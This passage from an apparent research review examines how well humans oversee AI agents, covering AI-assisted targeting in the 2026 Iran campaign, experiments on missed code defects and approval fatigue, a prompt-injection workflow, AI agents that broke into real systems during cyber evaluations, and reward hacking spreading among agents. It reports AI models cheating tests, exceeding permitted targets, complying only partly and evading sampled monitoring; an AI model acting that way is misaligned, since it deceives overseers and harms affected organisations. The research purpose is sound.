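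The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions. The researchers concluded that one person can deploy 100 robots in realistic conditions. The result is encouraging about command, but the study followed a single experienced commander and did not test whether anyone would notice a few robots quietly pursuing the wrong objective. The robots also used tactics that people had designed in advance, so they were less independent than agents that invent their own plans. Among 100 robots, a broken-down machine looks much like one following a bad instruction, and an overloaded person may not have time to find out which it is. The exercise therefore mainly shows that a person could keep acting under a heavy load, and provides little evidence about failures to notice or understand problems.

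### Human checking in the targeting of 2026

In the US air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, people had to check a machine's proposals much faster than in earlier wars. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon used the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. It combines data from many sources and lets staff plan strikes in one program, reducing hours or days of work to minutes.

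*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an article in The Decoder, cites earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If, hypothetically, 20 people had each worked one 12-hour shift reviewing those suggestions, they would have had about 14 minutes for each target. This illustrates how quickly a large volume of suggestions can use up the time for checking.

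The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the region, has said that humans make the final strike decisions. By his account, Maven is a decision-support system with a human in the loop. Public descriptions do not establish whether any part of it works as an agent.

On the first day of the campaign, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), while Iranian state media reported 182. US officials told the New York Times that an investigation had found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October, so most of what follows comes from officials speaking to reporters.

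The school in Minab stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images taken years before the strike showed a playground, new walls and separate entrances. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account that at least some analysts had noticed these changes but that nobody had entered them in the main targeting database. Officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. The Los Angeles Times likewise reported that an analyst's note had been missed and that computer systems did not share data.

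Somebody had therefore noticed the problem, but the information did not reach the people who needed it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. It is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison. The reviewers seem to have failed to understand what the site had become because others did not pass on what analysts had seen.

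AI's share of the blame remains unsettled. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, while Semafor's sources blamed people. Both could be right, because an outdated record can mislead both a program and the person checking it. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision, but this was his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. Even if he is right, that person may not have had the time or evidence to refuse.

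Witnesses at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. An article in Just Security makes the same argument in more detail, warning that speed leaves less time for review and that operators who defer to AI may turn oversight into a formality.

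The Patriot inquiries make this a reasonable concern, but testimony and commentary can't establish how well reviewers did their work in Iran. Investigators would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target, how many they rejected and how many of the rejected targets were actual mistakes. A low rejection rate alone could mean either that the suggestions were good or that reviewers hardly looked.

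Reviewers may also have lost a source of independent information before the war. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration ended a Pentagon programme for reducing civilian harm. The programme had called for deeper planning before attacks, including real-time maps of where civilians were. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties, though nobody can confirm that it would have identified this school.

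*Losing the Loop*, an essay by Annett and Giordano (2026) of the US National Defense University, argues that passive monitoring is not enough and proposes requiring human checkpoints when an operation reaches certain levels of risk. The essay offers no data. Judging by the Minab case, a checkpoint could fail if the reviewer has only the same outdated record as the machine.

US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). A program that compares recent satellite images with older ones might have flagged the school's new walls and playground, but one that relied on the same database as Maven would probably have confirmed the mistake, much as the unanswered IFF signal did for the Patriot crew.

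## Do people notice when an AI agent goes wrong?

Much of the research on people checking AI agents involves programming, because researchers can run the code to test whether it is correct. Unlike Patriot's computer, a coding agent also interprets instructions and chooses its own steps.

### Checking finished work

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short Python programming tasks. In each task an agent wrote a function, and the participant decided when it was ready to hand over. Two of the six functions were correct. Two had a visible failure, where the code failed an automatic check and a comment explained why. The other two had a silent defect, where the code passed the check but broke a requirement in the task description. The researchers told all participants at the start that the check covered only basic functions. Participants could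 read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or question the agent.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%) and noticed another four without fixing them, so they noticed about 45% in total. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained (79%), the participant rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking monitors how confident they are would therefore reveal little about whether a defect remains.

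Participants did more than the required check in 65 of the 71 cases, but much of that extra work could not have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not.

| How the review ended | Silent defects |
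|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required check alone | 6 |
| They made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its own code | 23 |
| They tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| They produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| They recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| They fixed it after a specific test | 26 |
| They fixed it another way | 2 |

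Whether people know what to test seems to depend on how well they know the work. Beginners fixed about 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience of using AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the concern about monitors who have never done the job they are checking, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

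After three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results, and the share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They checked about as often, but chose better tests and recognised more of the defects those tests exposed. Suspicion specific to an experiment may explain some of the improvement, since one participant said the first results suggested "a trap in the questions".

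Detecting inattention in the human monitor looks harder. Neither eye movements nor heart measurements reliably separated people who caught a defect from those who missed it. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on the others, but part of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Their own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat useful. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher, out of 5, for the one they caught.

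### How long a scare lasts

A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. If a single success is enough to make people less careful again, an agent's occasional obvious mistakes will not keep its monitor alert for long.

The evidence for this is thin, since the 11 results came from only six people. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 14 times out of 36 (39%). If extra alertness had merely worn off, detection should have returned to about that rate, but it fell to 9%. Chance probably explains part of the drop, though the difference remained statistically significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for task difficulty.

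The researchers' totals also disagree by one. They report that participants fixed 40% of the 35 silent defects that followed a visible failure, which is 14, but the fixes in the two groups add up to 13. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, the comparison becomes 12 of 24 against 2 of 11, a gap that could easily arise by chance. The researchers call the result suggestive.

The overall detection rate needs caution too. Detection ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so a different set of planted defects could have produced a very different average. Two-thirds of the tasks contained a failure, far more than a monitor would expect from a dependable agent. People generally detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, so the rate may be lower in real use. But one participant admitted trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant, which may have lowered the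 rate in the study.

Most importantly, the experiment tested how people review short, finished work. Participants knew when to look and had one function to check against a written list of requirements. Someone supervising an agent for hours has to decide when to look, and the fault may lie far back in the record. Even locating it in hindsight is difficult. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to label where the trouble started in 88 failed runs, and compared its labels with those of people who had marked the decisive mistake. In 37 of those runs, the model's label was earlier than the human one. The two labels had slightly different definitions, so this is not a count of human errors, but it suggests that problems often begin before the step that looks decisive.

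### What experienced users do

Usage data cover more ordinary work but include no planted defects. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervise the company's coding agent, Claude Code. By default the agent asks for approval before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions they did it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

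One interpretation is that people stop checking the agent because it usually works, much as participants did in the older complacency experiments. A user whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Anthropic favours a kinder explanation, that experienced users stop approving every action and instead watch the agent and step in when it matters. New users can refuse an action they dislike before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt. The company suggests that experienced users may also interrupt more often because they have a better sense of when to intervene.

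The figures fit both readings. Suppose that all users, new or experienced, interrupt 1% of turns when they approve actions by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, though nobody has become better or worse at spotting trouble. These rates are invented, but they show that a change of settings could produce the whole increase.

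Many interruptions also have little to do with noticing an error. When Anthropic had Claude sort a large sample of them by reason, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, and the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. Other users had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves. The comparison is also between people at different stages of use, and those who reach 750 sessions within months may have been unusual from the start.

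To separate the two readings, researchers would need to know how many errors there were to catch. They could plant the same errors in the sessions of new and experienced users, or have experts search a sample of finished sessions for mistakes. If experienced users are neglecting the agent, they should catch a smaller share of the errors than new users do, and interrupt only after the damage is visible. If they are intervening selectively, they should catch at least as large a share, soon after each error, and interrupt mostly at the riskiest steps. Following the same people over time would show whether individuals change as they gain experience.

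People were also less involved in harder work. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but 67% on complex ones. Anthropic thinks approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions, which it does more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent can ask only about uncertainty it detects, and it may not detect any when it has misread an order.

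Even these data provide little evidence about long missions. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, and in early January 2026 only one in a thousand ran past 45 minutes.

### Approving one step at a time

Automatic approval is attractive partly because of approval fatigue: people who face one routine request after another stop paying close attention. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for requests from coding agents, which may or may not reflect fatigue. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, two of them harmful. A careful reviewer who refuses those two and 12 others approves 93%. A tired reviewer who refuses 14 at random also approves 93%, but will usually let both harmful requests through.

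A rested reviewer can also miss a harmful sequence, because no single request reveals it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies the full invoices into a file called "report". It then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file has an ordinary name. The request is harmful only because of what the agent put into the file several steps earlier. A network-defence agent that disables one account after another, always within its permissions, creates the same difficulty for a reviewer.

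Hossain and colleagues tested four ways of presenting such requests. Each of 80 volunteers used one of the four displays to judge 12 requests, half of which were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
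| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The summary may have helped further by telling reviewers that the attachment came from the full invoices, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the summary than with the log, with a plausible range from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. When the harm depended on several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the summary or the log.

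The better displays also took more effort to use. People who saw the log or the summary rated their workload far higher than those who saw a short description, and took at least twice as long. At 200 requests a day, reading the summaries would take nearly two hours. A display that helps for 12 requests might therefore add to fatigue over a whole shift, and a 20-minute session could not show this. Harmful requests would also be much rarer in practice than in this experiment, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger under those conditions.

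The summary also has to be right. In a separate test, the automatic monitor behind it flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and gave no clear result for the other six. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice if a confidently worded summary was wrong.

### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues think that "oversight degrades the overseer", which is a deeper problem than badly designed requests. Someone using an agent is trying to get their own work done while judging whether each of the agent's actions is correct and safe, and what it might lead to. This load leads them to take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. The more they rely on these shortcuts, the less they practise the judgement that oversight requires.

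Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds fluent and confident, training could reward agents for writing reports that are easy to skim, and such reports would weaken oversight further. If an agent learned which parts of its work people seldom inspect, it might even confine its failures to those parts. The loop is plausible, but they present it as a risk and have not measured it in a working system.

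Their opponents might reply that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Participants in the programming experiment adapted once they had seen their results, but a monitor rarely gets a list of the silent failures they missed. Experience with agents had no detectable effect in either direction, so the experiment supports neither natural adaptation nor steady decline. It had 36 participants, who reported their own experience, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

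They argue that better tools and fuller explanations are necessary but not enough to solve the problem. An explanation can itself be wrong, and a tired person may not read it. No display can fix a shift that is too long or a reviewer who does not understand the task. Results from Hossain and colleagues are consistent with this, since people using the best display still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests.

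Others expect oversight to become unnecessary once AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably do what people intend. Mitchell and colleagues respond that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that training on human preferences depends on the same fallible judgement that oversight does. People tend to prefer agreeable, confident answers, including ones that make them less sceptical.

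The evidence only partly supports the slogan. Experiments support the claim that people check automation less carefully when it usually works, but it is much less certain from the deskilling studies that overseeing a system lastingly damages judgement. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on people's own reports and on early findings about AI-assisted essay writing, which is a different task from supervising an agent.

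Some of their remedies do not depend on the slogan being true. Reviewers could record their own judgement before seeing the agent's, or look at related actions together instead of one by one. An organisation could check whether review times are falling while approval rates stay the same, and give reviewers who miss a planted error a break or a different task. It could also keep reviewers separate from anyone who benefits from approval. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could misuse the results.

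### When agents entered real systems

Several AI agents broke into real organisations' computers in 2026 during tests of their hacking ability. These cases are evidence of how long a failure can go unnoticed outside an experiment. In four incidents, Anthropic had told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Each run lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, according to Anthropic's assessment, published in September.

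| Incident | Who noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| A Claude run in January | Anthropic, while collecting records for an outside investigator | About seven months |
| Three further incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in a search of old records | Up to about three months |
| A malicious package that Claude published during one of those three | The software repository's automatic security systems | About an hour |
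| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, on 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Five days at most |
| The same breach | OpenAI | About a week |

Anthropic began looking for incidents in its own test runs only because OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July. It started reviewing 141,006 runs two days later and found three incidents the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It managed to reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The first search missed the January incident, which came to light in August while staff were gathering records for METR, an independent AI evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

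In the other case, the victim was quicker to notice. Hugging Face detected the intrusion largely with its own AI tools, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and linked it to the breach the next day.

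These delays do not measure how well people pay attention, because nobody was watching most such tests. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The three incidents found in July involved six runs out of 141,006, so a random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of those runs.

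A person reading the January record would have found a clear signal that something was wrong. The model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it, but the command failed because of a configuration mistake. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and it also broke into outside systems. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

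Other records were more misleading. Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the malicious package, repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. An automatic monitor that Anthropic later ran on the record accepted this explanation and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The investigators had also taken the explanation largely at face value in July, when they reported that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September they wrote that they should not have made such strong claims based only on what the model said it believed. A human monitor who judges an agent by the agent's own account of its actions could make the same mistake.

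An alarm can also fail after it reaches a person. In separate work on its training environments, Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct automatic warnings as false positives, which left flawed environments in use for longer. For tests like the ones that went wrong, the company has since added a system that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone.

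Anthropic also replayed parts of the Mythos 5 record to see whether a correction would have worked. The model stopped in 90% of replays when researchers inserted a reminder of the permitted targets right before its next step, but in only 40% when three of its own turns came between the reminder and that step. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied in depth. This is close to what Sahoo calls correction absorption, though the evidence comes from edited replays, and a monitor could have repeated the order. If an agent doesn't act on a correction at once, the correction may become much less effective within a few steps, so a monitor who waits until the next scheduled check to see whether it worked may be too late.

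## How does watching a military agent differ from watching a chemical plant?

Some of Bainbridge's conclusions depend on the limits of human attention and memory, which apply in any job. Others depend on features of the process plants she wrote about, and a military AI agent lacks several of those features.

The comparison below simplifies both jobs. Real plants can confuse their operators too. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Mica Endsley gives the example of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, where workers had trouble seeing and understanding what the automated systems were doing before the 2010 disaster.

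| Feature | In the plant | With the agent | Bainbridge's premise that changes | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Engineers specify the path each variable should follow | Many different plans could serve the order | Somebody knows the right values | Harder |
| Source of information | Gauges measure the process separately from the controller | Much of the information is the agent's own account | The operator can read the process directly | Harder |
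| Opponent | Nobody is trying to hide the fault | An enemy can falsify the inputs | Faults are accidents | Harder |
| Correction | The valve moves or it doesn't | The agent replans, and may absorb the correction | The operator has some way to take control | Harder |
| Communications | Wired instruments report continuously | Links fail, or an enemy jams them | The operator can always look | Harder |
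| Stopping | Often safe, at a cost | May leave troops or a network exposed | Shutdown is often available | Harder, because false alarms cost more |
| Several failures at once | Usually separate faults | Agents read and copy each other's work | Faults are rare and unconnected | Mostly harder |
| Explanations | The controller shows readings | The agent can give reasons and ask for help | The operator has to work out the computer's reasons | Mixed |
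| Records | Logs of readings | Logs of every step | The operator relies on a picture held in memory | Easier, if somebody has time to read them |
| Staffing | One operator and a supervisor | A watch team | One person does the monitoring | Mixed |
| Pauses | The process runs on | Many tasks can wait | The operator has to catch up while the process runs | Easier |
| Workload | Long quiet periods | Quiet for some monitors, hectic for others | Little happens | Mixed |

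### Plans that may change

Monitors can compare a batch process or a waypoint drone with a set path, but an agent usually has no such path. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) adds that goals shift in military and emergency operations, so people change or discard even elaborate plans.

An agent can even do its job better by departing from its instructions. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, analyse a hypothetical intelligence agency whose AI agent reads suspects' chats and flags bomb plots. They treat this as a control loop, in which human controllers send commands and learn through a sensor how the system is behaving. In one scenario, the agent finds patterns that predict plots better than the search terms its controllers chose, and switches to them. The controllers notice the change,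 mistake it for a fault and force the agent back to their terms, which makes a missed plot more likely. A reactor operator has less reason to worry about making this mistake, because an automatic controller that holds the wrong temperature is very unlikely to be improving on the recipe.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extended Bainbridge's argument to systems that learn. She lists five ironies:

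1. AI is still not that intelligent, so people have to make up for what it can't do.
2. The more intelligent and adaptive an AI system is, the less people understand it.
3. The more capable it is, the worse people become at compensating for its shortcomings.
4. The more intelligent it is, the harder it is for people to see its limits and biases and know when to use it.
5. The more naturally it communicates, the harder it is for people to judge whether to trust it.

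Endsley's claim about intelligence is out of date. She was describing the chatbots of early 2023, and the agents of 2026 carry out long tasks that those chatbots could not have attempted. The rest of her argument still holds, because the other ironies get worse as AI gets better.

Bainbridge's point about understanding matters most when the monitor has to judge a plan. People learn what an AI system normally does mainly by using it, and an update can change that behaviour without them noticing. In the intelligence agency, for example, adding one search term to the agent's instructions might change how it treats every other conversation. The monitor's sense of what is normal would then be out of date, even though nothing had visibly broken.

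Corrections to a military agent are also harder to check. When a plant operator closes a valve, the flow soon shows whether it worked, but an agent may comply only in part. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents manage a simulated stock portfolio, with orders to reduce emissions for a while and then switch to maximising profit. In one version, newer models took over from an older one that had not switched properly. Most recognised the current goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they kept the old holdings, even though their instructions required them to use the whole budget. Anyone checking only the latest trades would have thought the agent was following its orders. The study shows that partial compliance can look complete, although it did not test human intervention, since the switch was part of the original order.

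### When the agent is also the gauge

Bainbridge relayed a suggestion that plants should wire the main readings directly to their displays and use software only for finer detail, so that operators could still see the process if the computer failed. Someone monitoring an AI agent may have no such direct reading, because the agent selects and words its own reports.

People normally judge a piece of information by its source, its age and whether other information conflicts with it. Endsley argues that fluent language removes these cues. The sentence "No military traffic at the bridge" reads the same whether a drone observed the bridge two minutes ago or two hours ago.

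An accurate report can also leave out the most important fact. Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, gave four models 64 written descriptions of chest scans. Each described a nodule (a small lump) and an unrelated danger, such as a collapsed lung pressing on the heart. When Shin asked for all significant findings, the models reported the danger almost every time. When he asked for a detailed assessment of the nodule, two models reported the danger in less than 10% of cases and the other two in about half. The models still produced the nodule assessment in 91% of cases overall, so the work looked complete.

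One could fairly object that the models did what Shin asked. He replies that instructions cause the same lapse in people, as when viewers counting basketball passes overlook someone in a gorilla suit. The dispute hardly matters for a monitor, because the danger goes unreported either way. An agent ordered to count trucks might similarly leave out a crowd of refugees on the same road. But this example extrapolates from written medical cases, and the effect was weaker for driving hazards, which were more conspicuous.

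The models also differed. In a smaller test of 24 cases, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 mentioned the danger 96% of the time even when instructed not to. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned it when asked only about the nodule, though few of its responses to that request were usable. The wide gap between the models is more informative than the rates themselves, because these models are no longer the newest.

Shin also found a promising remedy. He gave a second model both the original description and the narrow report, and asked it to look for anything important that the report had left out. It found the missing danger in all 24 cases that had one, and raised false alerts in 3 of the 24 cases that had none. The second model needed the original description to do this, so a reviewer who has only the agent's report cannot recover what the agent left out.

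The intelligence agency in Barrett and colleagues' analysis checks its agent in two ways. Staff read a sample of both flagged and unflagged conversations, and they compare the flags with threats they learn about from other sources. Sampling fails if the agent can predict which conversations staff will read and behaves well only on those. The analysis identifies this hazard, but nobody observed it happening. Comparing flags with outside intelligence avoids the problem, but that intelligence may arrive too late or not at all.

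### Deception, silence and the cost of stopping

An enemy who knows how a unit checks its agents can try to defeat the check, whereas a plant fault doesn't adapt to the people looking for it. In Sahoo's surveillance scenario, the enemy plants false sensor data that suggests a valuable target, and three of the eight drones accept it. A monitor who asks those three for confirmation will get the same answer from each, because they all rely on the same false data.

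When communications fail, the monitor loses evidence and silence becomes hard to interpret. Suppose jamming cuts off an agent 20 times for every time a serious fault does. A monitor who treats every silence as a fault will be wrong 20 times out of 21, and will probably stop reacting. An enemy could then use jamming to hide the moment an agent goes wrong.

Like Bainbridge's aircraft in flight, an agent defending a network during an attack cannot simply be shut down. This affects noticing problems as well as taking over, because a monitor who expects stopping the agent to do harm will want stronger evidence before reporting a suspicion. Barrett and colleagues add that controllers who depend on an agent may keep it running even when they know it makes mistakes.

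Sahoo proposes restricting an agent to reversible actions whenever a scheduled status report is missing. If monitors can also order that restriction themselves, they can act on a weak suspicion without abandoning the mission.

### Failures that spread

A plant engineer who doubts one thermometer can check it against two others, because separate instruments rarely develop the same fault at the same time. AI agents that read one another's work are less independent than those instruments.

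Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade rigging code to pass the test, but agents could report the fault instead. Among agents running one OpenAI model, 7% cheated when working alone, compared with 94% of those working in teams who saw in a shared record that the system had accepted a cheat.

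If one of three agents cheats, the other two will both cheat as well about 0.5% of the time at the solo rate, so a monitor who compares their answers will nearly always see a disagreement. If the other two have seen a cheat accepted, all three will agree about 88% of the time.

Catching the first cheat did not stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw those cheats in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

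A failure becomes easier to find as it spreads. If one agent in 256 is cheating, a random check of ten agents has a 4% chance of including it. Once 30% are cheating, the chance of catching at least one rises to 97%, but the monitor then has dozens of agents to correct.

Some of the results are more encouraging. Warnings from honest agents held cheating in the networks to 12%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents broke the rule. But Vaid studied only programming and planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results therefore don't show how often a failure would start among military agents, or whether a mistaken belief about a target would spread as easily as a trick for passing a test.

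Failure can also pass from one agent to its replacement. In the stock-trading simulation, newer models hardly drifted when they handled the task from the start, even under pressure to change goals. Several drifted when they continued from the record of an older model that had already drifted. Replacing a failing agent may therefore not help if the new one inherits its files. The effect varied by model and depended heavily on the task.

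### Where the agent's monitor is better off

Bainbridge wanted computers to make decisions in a way that people could follow. An agent can at least give reasons, and it can stop to ask questions, as Claude Code does. A plant's automatic controller could not ask for clarification when an instruction was ambiguous.

Endsley doubts that explanations help much during fast operations, because nobody has time to study the reasons for each action. She prefers displays that continuously show what the system is trying to do, what it will do next and how well it is coping. She cites two large meta-analyses in which this kind of transparency improved people's awareness. That benefit depends on the display being accurate, so it is greatest where the display draws on something other than the agent's own summary.

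Full logs are a clearer advantage. A plant's log records that a valve opened, while an agent's log can also contain the message that prompted an action and the reasoning before it. In most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the log contained evidence of the error before the failure became visible. A person can't read a day of these logs in time, but an automatic reviewer could find the few passages worth reading.

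Teams help less than one might expect. In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), Cymek, Jahn and Manzey put 36 volunteers in a simulated chemical-plant control room. One of the volunteers' three tasks was to compare an automatic system's diagnoses, such as "temperature high", with the raw readings. People working alone fully checked an average of 112 out of 144 diagnoses, while those who believed that a partner was checking the same system averaged 85. Together, two partners covered 125, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

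Psychologists call this social loafing. In two later experiments, *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) found that people with a partner detected 25% fewer failures than people working alone. When participants expected feedback on their own performance, the loss disappeared and pairs did better than individuals. Bergum and Lehr's trainees also did well in pairs, but they could talk to each other, whereas Cymek and colleagues separated theirs with a partition. A military watch team probably needs both conversation and individual feedback to benefit much from its extra members.

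A military agent can also be easier to pause than a chemical plant. A chemical reaction continues while the operator thinks, but an agent that is searching documents or drafting a plan can often wait 20 minutes without harm. That is about as long as the operators Bainbridge described took to build up their picture of a process before a shift. Pausing an agent that is tracking an incoming missile could be disastrous, so this advantage depends on the mission.

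Some monitors have too much to do, and different research applies to them. For someone handling messages from a dozen agents, complacency is a greater risk than the half-hour decline in vigilance. Rest breaks help bored monitors, but this person may need fewer agents to watch.

The monitor may not be able to say which problem they have. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found very little relationship between how aware people thought they were and how aware they actually were. In a survey she cites, 46% of Tesla drivers believed Autopilot improved their awareness, but 45% reported becoming more complacent. A commander who asks whether the watch team is keeping up may therefore get a sincere but wrong answer.

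### The same slow fault in both settings

Suppose a chemical reactor should stay at 80°C, and an alarm sounds at 85°C. Deposits slowly block the cooling pipes, so the controller opens the coolant valve further. Now suppose an AI agent has two drones and an order to watch a bridge for military vehicles without following anything into the nearby town. Every two hours it condenses its records to save space, and its version of the order changes slightly.

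| Hour | Reactor display | What the agent does | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80°C, valve 40% open | Both drones watch the bridge | "Watching the bridge. No military vehicles." |
| 2 | 80°C, valve 60% open | Its summary shortens the ban to "avoid the town" | "Watching the bridge. Two trucks crossed." |
| 4 | 80°C, valve 80% open | Its summary omits the ban, and one drone follows a truck into the town | "Tracking a truck from the bridge." |
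| 6 | 80°C, valve fully open | Both drones search the town for trucks | "Monitoring military traffic from the bridge." |
| 7 | 85°C, and the alarm sounds | A convoy crosses the bridge unseen | "No new crossings detected." |

For six hours, the most prominent information looks normal in both settings, but the plant operator has a second gauge, which shows the valve's position. Someone who knows that the valve usually stays near 40% open could become suspicious at hour 2. Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems also monitor for unusual movements like this. An alarm set to sound when the valve is 70% open would go off at hour 3, four hours before the temperature alarm.

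The agent's monitor could have something similar. A map that takes the drones' positions directly from their navigation equipment, not from the agent, would show one of them over the town at hour 4. The ban is precise enough for an automatic alarm at the town boundary. A limit for the rest of the order is harder to set, because the monitor might reasonably think that one drone is enough to watch the bridge and that following the truck shows initiative. By hour 7 the reactor's fault is obvious, but the agent's report is literally true and gives no hint that nobody is watching.

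Real agents lose instructions this way. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so developers have long-running agents replace older records with a summary, a process called compaction. In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) planted 20 unusual rules in a long simulated conversation and had a Claude model from 2025 summarise it repeatedly. On average, 91% of the rules survived one round, 62% survived two and 46% survived three. The model kept working with no sign of doubt and broke the rules it had lost.

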